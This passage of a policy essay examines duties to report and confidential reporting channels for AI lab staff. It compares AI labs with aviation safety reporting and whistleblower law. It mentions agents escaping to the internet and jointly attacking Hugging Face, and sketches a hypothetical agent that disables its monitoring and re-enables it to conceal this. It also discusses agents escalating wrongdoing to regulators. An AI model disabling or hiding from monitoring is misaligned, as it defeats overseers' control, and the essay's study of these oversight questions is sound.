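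By November the outside evaluators had started work at Anthropic, as Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company also delayed the initial training of its next model until at least January. It said it would experiment with waiting 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research on improving later ones (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

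It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused. Amodei borrowed its title and linked to it, but he gave the recent acceleration of AI progress and the attack on Hugging Face as his reasons for slowing down. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after one of them got around security safeguards and reached the internet. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had also alarmed politicians four days before Amodei's essay, and Berkowitz suggests the companies may have been trying to avoid a harsher crackdown.

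The letter's most likely contribution was to show researchers how many of their colleagues were worried. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the letter helped establish "common knowledge" that the industry might need to coordinate. A researcher who knows that hundreds of her colleagues share a concern will find it easier to mention in a meeting. But she may be no more willing to report a friend, since signing the letter didn't require accusing anyone.

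The letter also did not settle what staff could safely do afterwards. OpenAI and the three researchers it dismissed in October still disagree about whether the researchers followed the rules. An employee who relies on an unwritten norm has little evidence to cite if her managers later remember it differently. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how its staff may work with outside safety groups, which would turn part of that norm into a rule.

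## Do confidential channels bring out what a duty does not?

A researcher who distrusts her manager and doesn't want to confront a friend may still tell an outsider who will keep her name secret. American aviation has had a confidential channel like this since 1976, and it now receives around 100,000 voluntary reports a year. Many of them describe the writer's own mistakes, so the channel is better evidence about getting people to admit errors than about getting them to report colleagues.

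### Why pilots would not write to the regulator

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its way into Dulles Airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). Linda Connell, a former director of NASA's reporting system, recalls in AOPA's *Safety through confidentiality* that United had also told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which said it didn't know what to do with the information.

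The FAA started a reporting programme in the spring of 1975. It promised not to use reports against the people who wrote them, and it offered to waive some penalties. According to AOPA, the programme had received no reports after six months. Eisenbraun (1980) writes in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* that pilots had taken part in an earlier FAA study of near collisions and believed the agency had manipulated or left out their data. The main pilots' union told the FAA that if it wanted a reporting system, somebody else would have to receive the reports.

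The FAA turned to NASA, which already had scientists studying human error in aviation and had no power to punish pilots. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976 and at first received about 400 reports a month, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*.

Since the FAA had offered to waive penalties under both schemes, changing who received the reports probably made much of the difference. The comparison isn't perfect, because the pilots' organisations opposed the first scheme but recommended the second to their members after negotiating some changes. Still, an AI company whose reporting channel receives no reports should ask whether its staff trust whoever would read them.

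### How a report loses its name

FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the rules, and NASA describes how its staff apply them:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else describes what happened on a form. A strip at the top carries the writer's name and contact details.
2. Staff look for crimes and accidents. They send reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes. The FAA gets both kinds, with the names still attached.
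3. Two analysts read each report within five working days. If it describes an urgent hazard, they send a warning without names to an organisation that can fix it.
4. An analyst may telephone the writer to clear up details.
5. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the writer without keeping a copy. Analysts also delete anything else that could identify the writer or the other people involved.
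6. The most useful reports go into a public database, and NASA destroys the originals.

The analysts are mostly current or retired aviation staff. NASA bars them from also working for the FAA or an airline, to avoid conflicts of interest. They replace airport names in the database with "ZZZ". The FAA says nobody has breached the system's confidentiality while NASA has run it.

A report is confidential when NASA receives it and becomes anonymous once NASA returns the identifying strip to the pilot, because NASA can then no longer tell who wrote it. The strip is dated, so the pilot can also use it to prove that she reported, which is usually difficult for anyone who reports anonymously.

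### What the immunity covers

The system protects people from punishment in two ways. The FAA may not use a report, or anything it learns from one, to punish anybody, except in cases of crimes and accidents. And if the FAA hears about a violation from another source, it will not fine the person who reported it or suspend their licence, provided that:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unqualified or incompetent;
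- the FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
- the person sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The FAA can still record that the person broke a rule. The waiver removes only the penalty.

The original waiver was much broader, because one timely report protected everyone involved in the incident. In 1979 the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish it. He said the agency had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, but the immunity had blocked another 116. He also complained that one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have come close to a violation.

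Aviation groups objected, and John Burton, the congressman whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, replied that the FAA itself had caused more than a quarter of the lost cases by not checking with NASA in time. The two sides compromised by limiting the waiver to the person who files the report (Eisenbraun). William Reynard, who directed the system in the 1990s, thought such a system could conceivably succeed without the waiver, but that the ban on using reports as evidence was essential (Reynard, in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*).

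The ban matters most for peer reports. If a first officer writes to NASA about her captain's mistake, the analysts delete both their names, and the FAA can't use her report against him. She can warn other crews without feeling that she has betrayed him.

A similar rule at an AI company would cover an engineer who forgot to turn monitoring back on after a test, as well as the accidental click that Jasmine Wang says she reported at OpenAI. Whatever the reason for her dismissal, her colleagues would have known under such a rule that they could safely admit the same mistake.

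### What the reports can and cannot show

NASA's reporting system received 106,087 reports in 2023. According to NASA, the monthly total was generally above 10,000 by April 2026, although it was 8,846 that February, and the system had sent more than 8,150 safety alerts since it began.

Most of these reports now reach NASA through employers. In 2025 the agency estimated that it might receive up to 126,000 aviation reports a year, of which airlines would forward about 107,000 (NASA's *Supporting Statement*). Many airlines run their own reporting programmes under agreements with the pilots' union and the FAA, which gives limited immunity to pilots who use them. The total may therefore show that pilots will tell their employer if a regulator has agreed not to punish them for it, but it doesn't show that they would rather tell NASA.

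Reports to the system have led to fixes for hazards that no duty to report colleagues would have covered. Pilots flying over the California desert complained that mirrors at a solar power plant were dazzling them. Nobody had broken a rule, and the FAA had approved the plant. According to AOPA, NASA issued an alert, the complaints also reached the state's energy commission, and the plant eventually repositioned its mirrors. Connell estimated that about 42% of reports involve no violation.

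Counting voluntary reports doesn't show how often something happens, because they are not a representative sample, as NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* acknowledges. If reports of confusing signs at one airport double, the signs may have become worse, or a pilot may have reminded her colleagues to fill in the form. Reports to NASA's system fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic, but those numbers don't show whether flying became safer. NASA's analysts are also not allowed to contact other people to check whether a report is true.

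NASA also cannot make anyone act on the reports it receives. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Several reporting systems had recorded thousands of close encounters between helicopters and airliners there, but the FAA mostly examined them one at a time to see whether anyone had broken a rule, according to Washington Examiner's *NTSB* (2026). After a near collision in 2013, a local working group recommended moving helicopter traffic away from the airport, but the FAA never did. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* adds that the agency did not act on recommendations from its own local controllers.

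An NTSB specialist said that some FAA staff also feared retaliation for reporting, and that managers often discouraged reports because they made the facility look bad. The NTSB's chair told Congress that the investigation had found deficiencies in the FAA's safety culture (Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*). American aviation had by then had the world's best-known confidential channel for almost fifty years, so such a channel evidently does not fix bad management or inattentive regulation.

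### Britain's small schemes and Europe's duty

Britain has had a similar aviation scheme, CHIRP, since 1982. It is independent of employers and the regulator, and now covers shipping too. It accepted 489 aviation reports in the year to March 2024, down from 647 the year before (CHIRP's *Annual Aviation Report FY2023 24* (2024)). Britain has far fewer flights than the US, and its airlines and regulator have their own reporting systems. CHIRP's reports come mainly from people who don't want to use those systems.

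CHIRP passes a concern to another organisation only if the person who raised it agrees, and then without identifying details, according to CHIRP's *Aviation Programme*. This gives the reporter more control than in the American system, where analysts decide whether to send an alert. It also means CHIRP could learn of a serious hazard and be unable to tell anyone.

Since 2005, structural engineers in Britain have been able to report unsafe designs, materials and buildings to a scheme called CROSS, which removes names and locations and publishes the reports with comments from experts. In May 2019, its sister committee issued an alert about a lightweight concrete known as RAAC, after part of a school roof in Kent had collapsed. The warning was correct and public, but more than four years passed before the government told more than a hundred schools in England to close buildings containing RAAC,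 in August 2023, days before the start of term.

The European Union makes many aviation reports compulsory and protects the people who write them. Under Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, pilots, controllers, maintenance engineers and others must report listed events within 72 hours, usually to their employer. The employer then has 72 hours to tell the national authority. Employers may not punish staff on the basis of a report, whether they wrote it or are mentioned in it. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct, or a severe and obvious disregard of a clear risk.

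| Scheme | Is reporting compulsory? | Who receives reports? | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS (US aviation) | No | NASA | NASA removes names, and the FAA waives some penalties |
| CHIRP (UK aviation and shipping) | No | An independent charity | It shares a concern only with the reporter's consent |
| CROSS (UK buildings) | No | An independent body of engineers | It removes names and locations before publishing |
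| Regulation 376/2014 (EU aviation) | Yes, for listed events | Usually the employer, then the national authority | Employers may not punish honest mistakes |

Reynard argued that compulsory systems may collect more reports but worse ones, because people fill in the form superficially when they are unsure how it will be used. He thought volunteers write more carefully because they want the problem solved. That is plausible, but he ran a voluntary system and gave no figures to support the comparison. The European rule also limits what employers can do with a report, which removes part of his objection.

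Europe's example shows that a duty to report doesn't have to threaten the colleague whose mistake is reported. The list of events, like Australia's rule on intoxicated doctors, also means people don't have to judge how dangerous a colleague was.

Hospitals can miss much of the harm to patients when staff are unsure what to report. In 2012, inspectors from the US Department of Health and Human Services studied harm that hospital care had caused to a sample of older and disabled patients. All the hospitals had incident reporting systems, but these had captured only about 14% of the harm. Staff had not recognized 62% of the harmful events as something to report, and another 25% were of a kind they usually reported but had not this time. In 2025 the inspectors found that hospitals had failed to capture half of such harm in a sample from 2018. The two studies may not be exactly comparable, but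 the later figure is a clear improvement.

Confidentiality would do little to make a nurse report a bedsore that they regard as an ordinary complication. AI researchers may similarly come to regard an agent's odd behaviour as normal, especially if they see it every week.

### Channels for AI insiders

The European AI Office opened its reporting tool in November 2025. People can report anonymously in any official EU language, and the office can ask them questions through a secure inbox without learning who they are. The office does not seem to have published how many reports it has received, so nobody outside the office can judge whether insiders trust the tool. In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, Ganz and Koch suggest that American insiders might take their concerns to Europe if they can't find an expert recipient at home.

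Ganz and Koch have some evidence that insiders want a confidential channel. In a survey of employees at frontier developers by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that Koch founded, every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Ganz and Koch do not give the number of respondents, and people who answer a whistleblowing charity's survey may be unusually worried. The result should still concern anyone designing a government channel, because the FAA's first programme failed when pilots distrusted the recipient of their reports.

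Some insiders don't know which channels they already have. One American insider told the AI Whistleblower Initiative that even asking about the company's whistleblowing procedures felt uncomfortable (*AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report*). Researchers should be able to find out how to report a manager without asking that manager. SB 53 has since required large developers in California to offer an anonymous internal channel and tell staff about their rights.

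The AI Whistleblower Initiative also offers insiders free legal and technical advice. In 2024 the law professor Kevin Frazier proposed an AI safety hotline that employees could contact for an expert's informal opinion before deciding whether to blow the whistle. The Initiative says some European countries already fund independent advisers for potential whistleblowers in any industry.

An adviser can help a researcher decide whether to report, though she can't pause an experiment. The researcher who saw an agent twice contact an outside computer could ask, in general terms and without naming the company or the model, whether this is common in security exercises and what an innocent explanation would look like. Showing the adviser the log itself would disclose confidential material outside the company, and SB 53 does not protect disclosures to private advisers. A hotline is therefore most useful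 for questions that need few details.

A researcher could raise a concern inside her company through a representative. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes that a government-run AI project should have a channel for technical staff who think something is unsafe. A representative would argue their case so that they could stay anonymous, and the channel would have to resolve the disagreement rather than just record it. This would help researchers whose managers already know about a risk and have accepted it. The representative would have to understand the work well enough to answer technical objections, or keep going back to the researcher for help.

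### Outsiders with a desk in the lab

An embedded assessor is an independent evaluator who works inside an AI company with access like an employee's. In March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. The inquiry by METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI that summer included six days on site. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the chief executives of both companies have since promised to host embedded assessors.

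Charnock and colleagues want the assessments to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Assessors would be able to interview staff, join meetings and read logs and incident reports. They would report their findings to a senior employee responsible for safety, then take serious or unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body. If that failed, particularly serious concerns would go to a government body.

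The proposal is about checking companies, but it could also make peer reports much easier. A researcher could mention the two log entries to an assessor who already had permission to read the log. The assessor could then examine the log as part of her ordinary work and raise the problem without revealing that anyone had pointed it out. She could also check the facts, which NASA's analysts cannot do.

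Staff would have to be clearly allowed to talk to assessors, as Tomek Korbak's dispute with OpenAI suggests. If an agreement lets assessors question staff but leaves staff unsure what they may say, cautious staff will say as little as possible.

Assessors need protection too. Ganz and Koch report that legislators removed protection for outside evaluators from SB 53 at the last minute, and that confidentiality agreements can stop evaluators from warning a regulator or the public. Assessors may also hesitate to annoy a company that their organisation depends on for access. NASA's analysts don't have this problem, because no airline can stop them from reading reports.

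### What transfers to an AI lab

Aviation produces so many small, similar events that one pilot is easy to hide among the others. Airline and air taxi pilots sent NASA 4,695 reports in February 2026 alone. An AI project, by contrast, might have eight people, three of whom can open a particular log. If one of them reports something about that log, removing her name still leaves three suspects, and the company's access records may identify her within minutes.

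Analysts could remove more details, such as the company, the model and the type of experiment. This might not hide her either, because there are so few frontier developers. A warning that "an agent somewhere contacted an outside computer" would also be too vague to act on. A recipient could protect her better by waiting for a routine inspection to give it another reason to look at the log, but it couldn't wait long if the training run ended in nine days.

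Secrecy creates a second difficulty. NASA can publish nearly everything it learns because a description of a confusing runway sign helps pilots and endangers nobody. Reports from AI labs would often contain hazardous details or trade secrets, so an AI version would have to send many of its warnings only to security staff at the companies and a few officials. Most researchers would never see what their reports had achieved, and Reynard thought most people would stop reporting if they saw no results. Whoever receives a report could at least tell the reporter privately what happened.

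Warnings between companies are nevertheless the best reason to copy aviation. United's pilots knew about the hazard near Dulles six weeks before TWA's crew encountered it. About as much time passed between the late May sighting of OpenAI's agents on the internet and the attack on Hugging Face. If a member of the team that saw the agents had written to a body like NASA's, and its analysts had worked as quickly as NASA's do, they could have warned other developers in early June to look for similar behaviour. They could also have alerted OpenAI's leaders, though this might not have led anyone to stop the tests.

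The American system would be much less useful against the engineer who switches off monitoring to save time. He acts deliberately, so no waiver would cover him, but a colleague's report would reach the regulator without the engineer's name. The recipient could warn every lab that monitoring is too easy to switch off, and a good lab would then make it harder. To stop the engineer in the meantime, somebody would have to identify him to a person with authority over him.

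## How could a duty be designed for AI labs?

A duty to report needs someone with the authority to impose it. An AI company could write the duty into its employment contracts, a legislature could pass a law, or a professional body could make reporting a condition of membership.

### Who could impose it

An employer could impose a duty fastest, because it could add a reporting rule to its contracts within weeks. It could dismiss people who broke the rule, but the rule would bind only its own staff, and the company would decide who received the reports and whether to act on them. In California, the company could not make its own channel the only one, because Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, as reproduced by FindLaw, bars employers from adopting any policy that stops staff from reporting violations of the law to a government agency.

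A legislature could bind every frontier developer at once and fine individuals as well as companies. Or it could require each company to impose a duty on its staff and leave discipline to the company. Either way, it would have to define who owes the duty, and do so more clearly than SB 53 defines the employees it protects.

A professional body would have the hardest task, because AI development is not a profession in the way medicine is. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, finds that it lacks four things that doctors have:

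- **A common aim.** Doctors are supposed to put the patient first. AI developers have no equivalent of a patient, and their employers' interests may conflict with the public's.
- **A shared history.** Medicine has spent centuries working out what a good doctor does. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable tradition.
- **Ways to put principles into practice.** Hospitals have ethics committees and detailed policies. AI developers mostly have to decide for themselves what a word like "fairness" requires.
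- **Accountability.** A doctor can lose her licence or face a malpractice suit, while a software engineer whose professional society expels him can carry on working.

The missing history is a serious problem for a duty to report, because people need shared standards to recognise when a colleague has fallen short. Writing a code would not by itself supply these standards. Mittelstadt cites a study in which the Association for Computing Machinery's code had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. He also cites a review of codes in general, which found that they reduced unethical behaviour only when organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture.

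Mittelstadt thinks developers of high-risk AI may need to be licensed, perhaps starting with those who build systems such as facial recognition for the police. But he warns that codes for individuals can draw attention away from unethical companies and business models. A duty to report could do the same if a company punished a junior engineer for staying silent about a project its executives had rushed.

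*The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* argues that critics of professional codes treat as fixed conditions that societies could change. It proposes national registers and a compulsory licence for anyone who develops medium- or high-risk AI. Companies can currently replace a developer who refuses to do unethical work, but the threat of replacement would be much weaker if every possible replacement had to follow the same code. The paper concedes that it is hard to define an AI developer, that rival bodies might publish conflicting codes, and that large technology companies might gain influence over whoever writes the codes.

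This argument works better for refusing to do dangerous work than for reporting it. A company may have to cancel a test if nobody will run it, but it can still punish a lone person who reports a test afterwards. Even refusal may not stop the work, because the company may be able to give the task to an AI agent, which has no licence to lose. The surveys of American doctors also show that licences have not made them reliable reporters. Registers might eventually help, but for the next few years any duty with a real penalty would have to come from employers or legislatures.

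### When reporting is part of the job

Suppose a company pays an evaluator to look for dangerous behaviour in its models. She finds some and reports it, and her manager demotes her. The company may argue that she was only doing her job, so her report was not whistleblowing. Lawyers call a report like hers "duty speech", meaning speech that is part of an employee's work.

*The Garcetti Virus* (Modesitt, 2011) traces this argument to a 1998 case. Willis, an employee of the US Department of Agriculture, had to check whether farms were following a soil-protection programme. He decided that several were not, and his supervisor overruled him on six of seven. Willis complained, and said the department then retaliated. The federal appeals court that hears such cases ruled that he had merely carried out his everyday duties and had taken no personal risk for the public good.

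The same court confirmed the rule in 2001, with exceptions for employees who went outside the normal chain of command or who reported something they would not ordinarily report. In 2006, the Supreme Court's decision in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* placed a similar limit on government employees' right to free speech. Employers then used the argument more often against claims under state whistleblower laws, with some success. Congress relaxed the rule for federal employees in 2012.

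Modesitt's main objection is that doing one's job properly can put it at risk. A supervisor may welcome a report, be indifferent to it or want to suppress it. An employee needs protection only in the last case, because that is when reporting endangers her job.

Some employees report problems as a routine part of their job. *Issue Spotting Is Not Whistleblowing*, a law firm's advice to companies, explains that distinguishing this work from whistleblowing helps employers manage underperforming staff in roles such as compliance and internal audit. That is a reasonable concern, because an evaluator who does poor work should not become impossible to dismiss. But a company can address this concern by proving that her work was poor, without denying that her reports deserve protection.

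American courts are divided on whether whistleblower laws protect employees who report problems as part of their job, according to the employment law firm Littler. New Jersey's highest court rejected employers' argument against protection in 2015, according to Proskauer's *NJ High Court Rules Watchdog Employees Protected Under State Whistleblower Law* (2015). Most Labor Department judges have also declined to apply *Garcetti* to claims under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, according to Zuckerman Law's *Disclosures made in the course of performing one’s job duties are protected*.

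California has two relevant laws, each stronger where the other has a gap. Section 1102.5 has expressly covered reports that employees make as part of their job since January 2014, according to Work Lawyers' *Labor Code § 1102.5, California’s Whistleblower Retaliation Law*. It also covers reports that concern only a co-worker's wrongdoing, as Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2022) explains, so it suits reports about colleagues well. But it does not apply when an employer acts against someone for breaching trade-secret confidentiality, and much of what happens in an AI lab could be a trade secret.

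SB 53's whistleblower section has no trade-secret exception, but it doesn't mention reports that employees make as part of their jobs. This omission is strange, because the section covers employees responsible for dealing with the risk of serious incidents. A company could argue that the legislature left such reports out on purpose. I expect that argument would fail, since the section expressly protects reports to a superior, but an evaluator would have to go to court to find out.

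A duty to report would extend this problem to all researchers, because reporting dangerous work would become part of their jobs. In a state whose courts accept the employers' argument that reports made as part of a job aren't protected, a legislature that imposed the duty could accidentally remove protection from the people who obeyed it.

*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide that the AI Whistleblower Initiative published in July, proposes that legislatures explicitly protect duty speech (reports that employees make as part of their job) "without heightened scrutiny". An evaluator would then have to prove no more than any other employee, and the burden of proof would be the same as under SB 53.

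Ganz and Koch also want the law to presume retaliation if a company punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report. An evaluator who files a report every month would always be within the 90 days, so the company would have to justify any action it took against her. A legislature could reduce this problem by applying the presumption only to reports that employees formally label as safety concerns.

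The penalty for silence could be very unequal, as two of Ganz and Koch's other recommendations suggest. They want victims of retaliation to recover equity they lose. Median reported pay for engineers at Anthropic is about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. They also want temporary permission to stay in the US for foreign employees whose visas depend on their jobs. If a company dismissed two researchers for failing to report the same experiment, one might find another job within a month while the other had to leave the country.

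### Four designs

The choices involved in drafting a duty could produce hundreds of different rules. The four in this table differ enough to show the effects of the main choices.

| | Broad duty | Rule-breach duty | Safety-staff duty | Confidential channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must report** | Everyone who works at a frontier developer, including contractors | Everyone who works at the company, including contractors | Evaluators, monitoring staff and security staff | Nobody |
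| **Threshold** | Reasonable belief that AI work at any lab seriously endangers outsiders | Knowledge that someone has broken a written safety rule | Reasonable belief, from their own work, that a project seriously endangers outsiders | Any honest concern |
| **Recipient** | A government office | A safety officer who answers to the board | The head of safety, then the board, then a regulator if neither acts | An independent body that cannot punish anyone |
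| **Safe harbour** | No punishment for honest but mistaken reports, and a lower penalty for participants who come forward | No discipline for accidental breaches that people report within a day, including their own | Protection for reasonable mistakes and for duty speech | The body removes names, and employers may not use a report as evidence, as in American aviation |
| **Penalty for silence** | A fine or a ban from frontier work | A warning, or dismissal for deliberate concealment | Removal from the role, or dismissal | None |

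The broad duty would need a statute, because no employer can fine its staff on the government's behalf or tell them to report on other companies to a public office. A company could adopt the rule-breach duty now, without a statute. Under that duty, the safety officer answers to the board because Ganz and Koch recommend keeping internal channels independent of executives and the legal department, who may have approved the work being reported.

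The safety-staff duty is attractive because it binds people who know what to look for and chose a job that involves looking for it. Van Loo (2026) gives a reason to doubt it in *A Public Calling for Private Employees*. American companies already employ about as many lawyers, compliance officers and risk managers as there are police officers on patrol. The number of compliance officers alone rose from 273,000 in 2016 to about 384,000 in 2023. Van Loo would rather rely on core employees such as engineers and scientists, whom he considers a cheaper and more legitimate source of enforcement. He wants them to have confidential ways to contact regulators, and wants society to see them as having a duty to the public as well as to shareholders.

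His criticism applies only partly to AI evaluators, who do technical work and understand the models much better than a typical compliance officer would. But the engineers who run an experiment will often see a problem before any evaluator does, and the safety-staff duty does not cover them.

### A colleague disables a required safeguard

On a Friday evening, an engineer switches off the required monitoring on an agent so that its test will finish by Monday. A teammate notices the change in a shared settings file.

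The rule-breach duty works best here because the teammate can see that the monitoring is off. She tells the safety officer, who can turn it back on that night. If the engineer had permission, perhaps because the monitor needed repairs, the officer can confirm this in a few minutes, and the engineer has to deal with a phone call at most. In California, if the company's published safety framework required the monitoring, section 1102.5 would probably protect her report even though her job required her to make it.

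Under the broad duty, the teammate must first decide whether strangers are in serious danger. She may sincerely think they are not, and keep quiet. If she does report, the government office may not read her message until Monday, when the test is over, and the engineer who had permission could face an official inquiry.

The safety-staff duty does not apply to the teammate. Someone on the monitoring team might notice that the data had stopped, but a team that watches hundreds of tests could easily mistake this for a technical fault. If the engineer is a friend, the teammate could report him through the confidential channel, but the body that runs it removes his name before passing on a warning, so it can't get anyone to stop him before Monday.

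Even the rule-breach duty could harm an innocent person. A second teammate may have opened the same file that evening to change something else and not noticed the monitoring. If the company treats its access records as proof of what people knew, it could dismiss him for concealment. The company should have to show that he understood what he saw, even though some people who did understand would then escape punishment.

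### A team follows the rules on a project that one member thinks reckless

Nine people are training a model to evade monitoring so their company can learn to build better monitors. They follow every written rule, and the board has approved the project. One of the nine believes the model will learn to escape the company's control.

Nobody has broken a rule, so a duty to report rule breaches does not cover the danger. The company could write more rules, but they would not cover every danger its staff have not yet imagined.

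Under the broad duty, she has to report, and the government hears about a risk it might otherwise have missed. Her eight colleagues may stay silent as long as they honestly and reasonably think the project is safe. But if the model escapes, investigators will search their old messages for doubts. Someone who wrote "this makes me nervous" and later changed their mind for good reasons could face a fine. Researchers would learn to stop writing down their doubts, which would make the next dangerous project harder to question.

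Under the safety-staff duty, an evaluator must tell the head of safety and then the board. This is useful if she has new evidence, but otherwise she is just repeating an argument she has already lost. Her report is more valuable when it reaches the regulator, provided someone there can judge it. Ganz and Koch therefore want any agency that receives such reports to have technical experts on AI, or quick access to them.

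The confidential channel lets her seek a second opinion without exposing her colleagues to punishment. But the project is legal, so section 1102.5 would not protect her if the company found out she had used it. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the Institute for Law & AI, recommends protecting good-faith reports of a "substantial and specific" danger, as Illinois already does for employees in every industry. If companies fear for their secrets, the institute suggests protecting only reports to a secure government office. With that protection, the channel would be a reasonable option for her, though she could still decide to say nothing.

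### A friend at a rival lab describes a dangerous training run

A researcher hears over dinner from a friend at another company that his team is training an agent with open internet access, and that the required monitoring has been failing for a week. She has seen no documents that confirm this.

If a researcher tells a friend about a dangerous failure at his lab and she reasonably believes him, the broad duty obliges her to report what he said. Since only a few people know about the failure, his employer may quickly work out who talked and dismiss him. He may also be fined because he told a friend instead of the government. The duty would have revealed a real danger, but it would have harmed the person who did most to reveal it, and other researchers would become more careful about what they told their friends.

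She could get into legal trouble too. LawAI explains that since 2016 federal law has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official, but only if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. If the training run is reckless but legal, she may not have this immunity. A legislature that required her to report such a run would have to extend the immunity first.

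It would be a mistake to have a researcher who hears about dangerous work at a rival lab tell her own company's safety officer, even though a scientist might tell a university research office about an experiment abroad. A company that required its researchers to pass on whatever they heard about other labs would be collecting its competitors' secrets. LawAI similarly worries that protecting too many disclosures would let companies obtain a rival's secrets by hiring its staff. The rule-breach and safety-staff duties should therefore cover only the employee's own company, which means that neither obliges her to do anything in this case.

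If the friend's company had a duty to report rule breaches, he would have to tell someone who could fix the problem, because he knows first-hand that required monitoring has failed. He might still prefer to complain over dinner, but she could at least remind him that he was risking his job by not reporting it.

If his company has no such rule, the confidential channel is the best option. Either of them could use it, and the independent body that runs it could wait for a second source or ask several labs the same question so that none could tell which lab had prompted it. The researcher has some protection from her own employer, since Seyfarth notes that section 1102.5 covers reports of wrongdoing by third parties. But the section doesn't list an independent body as a recipient, so a legislature would have to add it or have the government run the channel.

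### An AI agent does the risky work and nobody is watching

An engineer asks an agent to speed up a training process and goes to bed. Overnight, the agent finds that monitoring slows the process, so it switches the monitoring off, then turns it back on before the engineer wakes up.

All four designs depend on a person finding out about the dangerous work. This will be a problem more often if companies automate more of their research. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that the models companies use internally often have access to training systems and security controls, and that automated research could move too fast for people to oversee.

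Suppose a teammate finds the gap in the logs a week later. The rule-breach duty obliges her to report it only if the company's rule covers breaches by agents as well as by people. Under the broad duty, an official might argue that the engineer must have suspected something when the work finished so quickly, and try to fine him for not reporting something that happened while he slept. The safety-staff duty is most likely to produce an early report, because monitoring staff can set an alarm for any run whose data stops. The confidential channel would be useful later for warning other labs that agents may do this.

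### Should the agents report?

In *Whistleblowing and the machine*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that in some contexts AI agents should themselves have a duty to escalate evidence of severe wrongdoing by the organisations that make or deploy them. They propose that an agent go first to the company's compliance staff, then to an independent auditor, and finally to a regulator. It should not email a newspaper or post on social media, which they call "random snitching".

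They sketch a system in which an institution checks every such report:

1. The agent must have had privileged access to the information, through its role or the system it works in.
2. It must allege serious wrongdoing by the company, which can be actual, suspected or anticipated.
3. The allegation must make sense, and reliable records must not contradict it.
4. The agent must have used an authorised channel, starting with compliance staff unless the matter is urgent. The report moves up to the auditor or regulator if they fail to act in time.

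If a report passes, the institution replaces the agent's identity with a pseudonym, restricts access to the information and opens an investigation. If it fails, the institution treats it as an unauthorised disclosure. Hiding the agent's identity has some purpose even though an agent cannot worry about its career, because a company could modify or shut down an agent that embarrassed it.

In the case of the sleeping engineer, a second agent that reviewed the training process could alert the safety officer within seconds. But the scheme deals with reports about companies, and Slavkovik and colleagues think reports about other agents are perhaps the hardest to justify, because it is unclear how much one agent knows about another. An AI lab could solve that by giving the reviewing agent the logs. Making sure the reviewer was trustworthy would be harder, since it might be a copy of the same model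 with the same faults. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked together, so a company can't assume that one agent will report another.

Privacy is another difficulty. Slavkovik and colleagues discuss a smart speaker that overhears a terrorist plot, and a smart house that detects marijuana smoke in a teenager's room and calls the police. They personally favor very strong privacy at home, and their scheme does not treat reports about users as whistleblowing. Privacy at work matters less, but researchers would probably write fewer messages if they knew an agent was reading them for signs of wrongdoing.

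People could also abuse the system. A researcher might plant misleading records to make an agent accuse a rival, and an attacker might use the reporting route to extract a company's secrets. Slavkovik and colleagues want safeguards against both, but their sketch leaves out most of the engineering. EU law protects human whistleblowers, but it is unclear whether that protection extends to an engineer who builds an agent that reports, or who would be liable if the agent wrongly accused someone.

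Companies have little reason to voluntarily build AI agents that report dangerous work, since they would be paying for a feature that could expose them. Slavkovik and colleagues reply that organisations don't like human whistleblowers either, but the law still protects them. However, a legislature can't punish an agent for staying silent as it could punish a researcher, so it would have to require companies to build agents that report, and penalise companies that didn't.

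A person would still have to decide whether to act on what the agent reported, as OpenAI's on-call staff had to do with the June alert.
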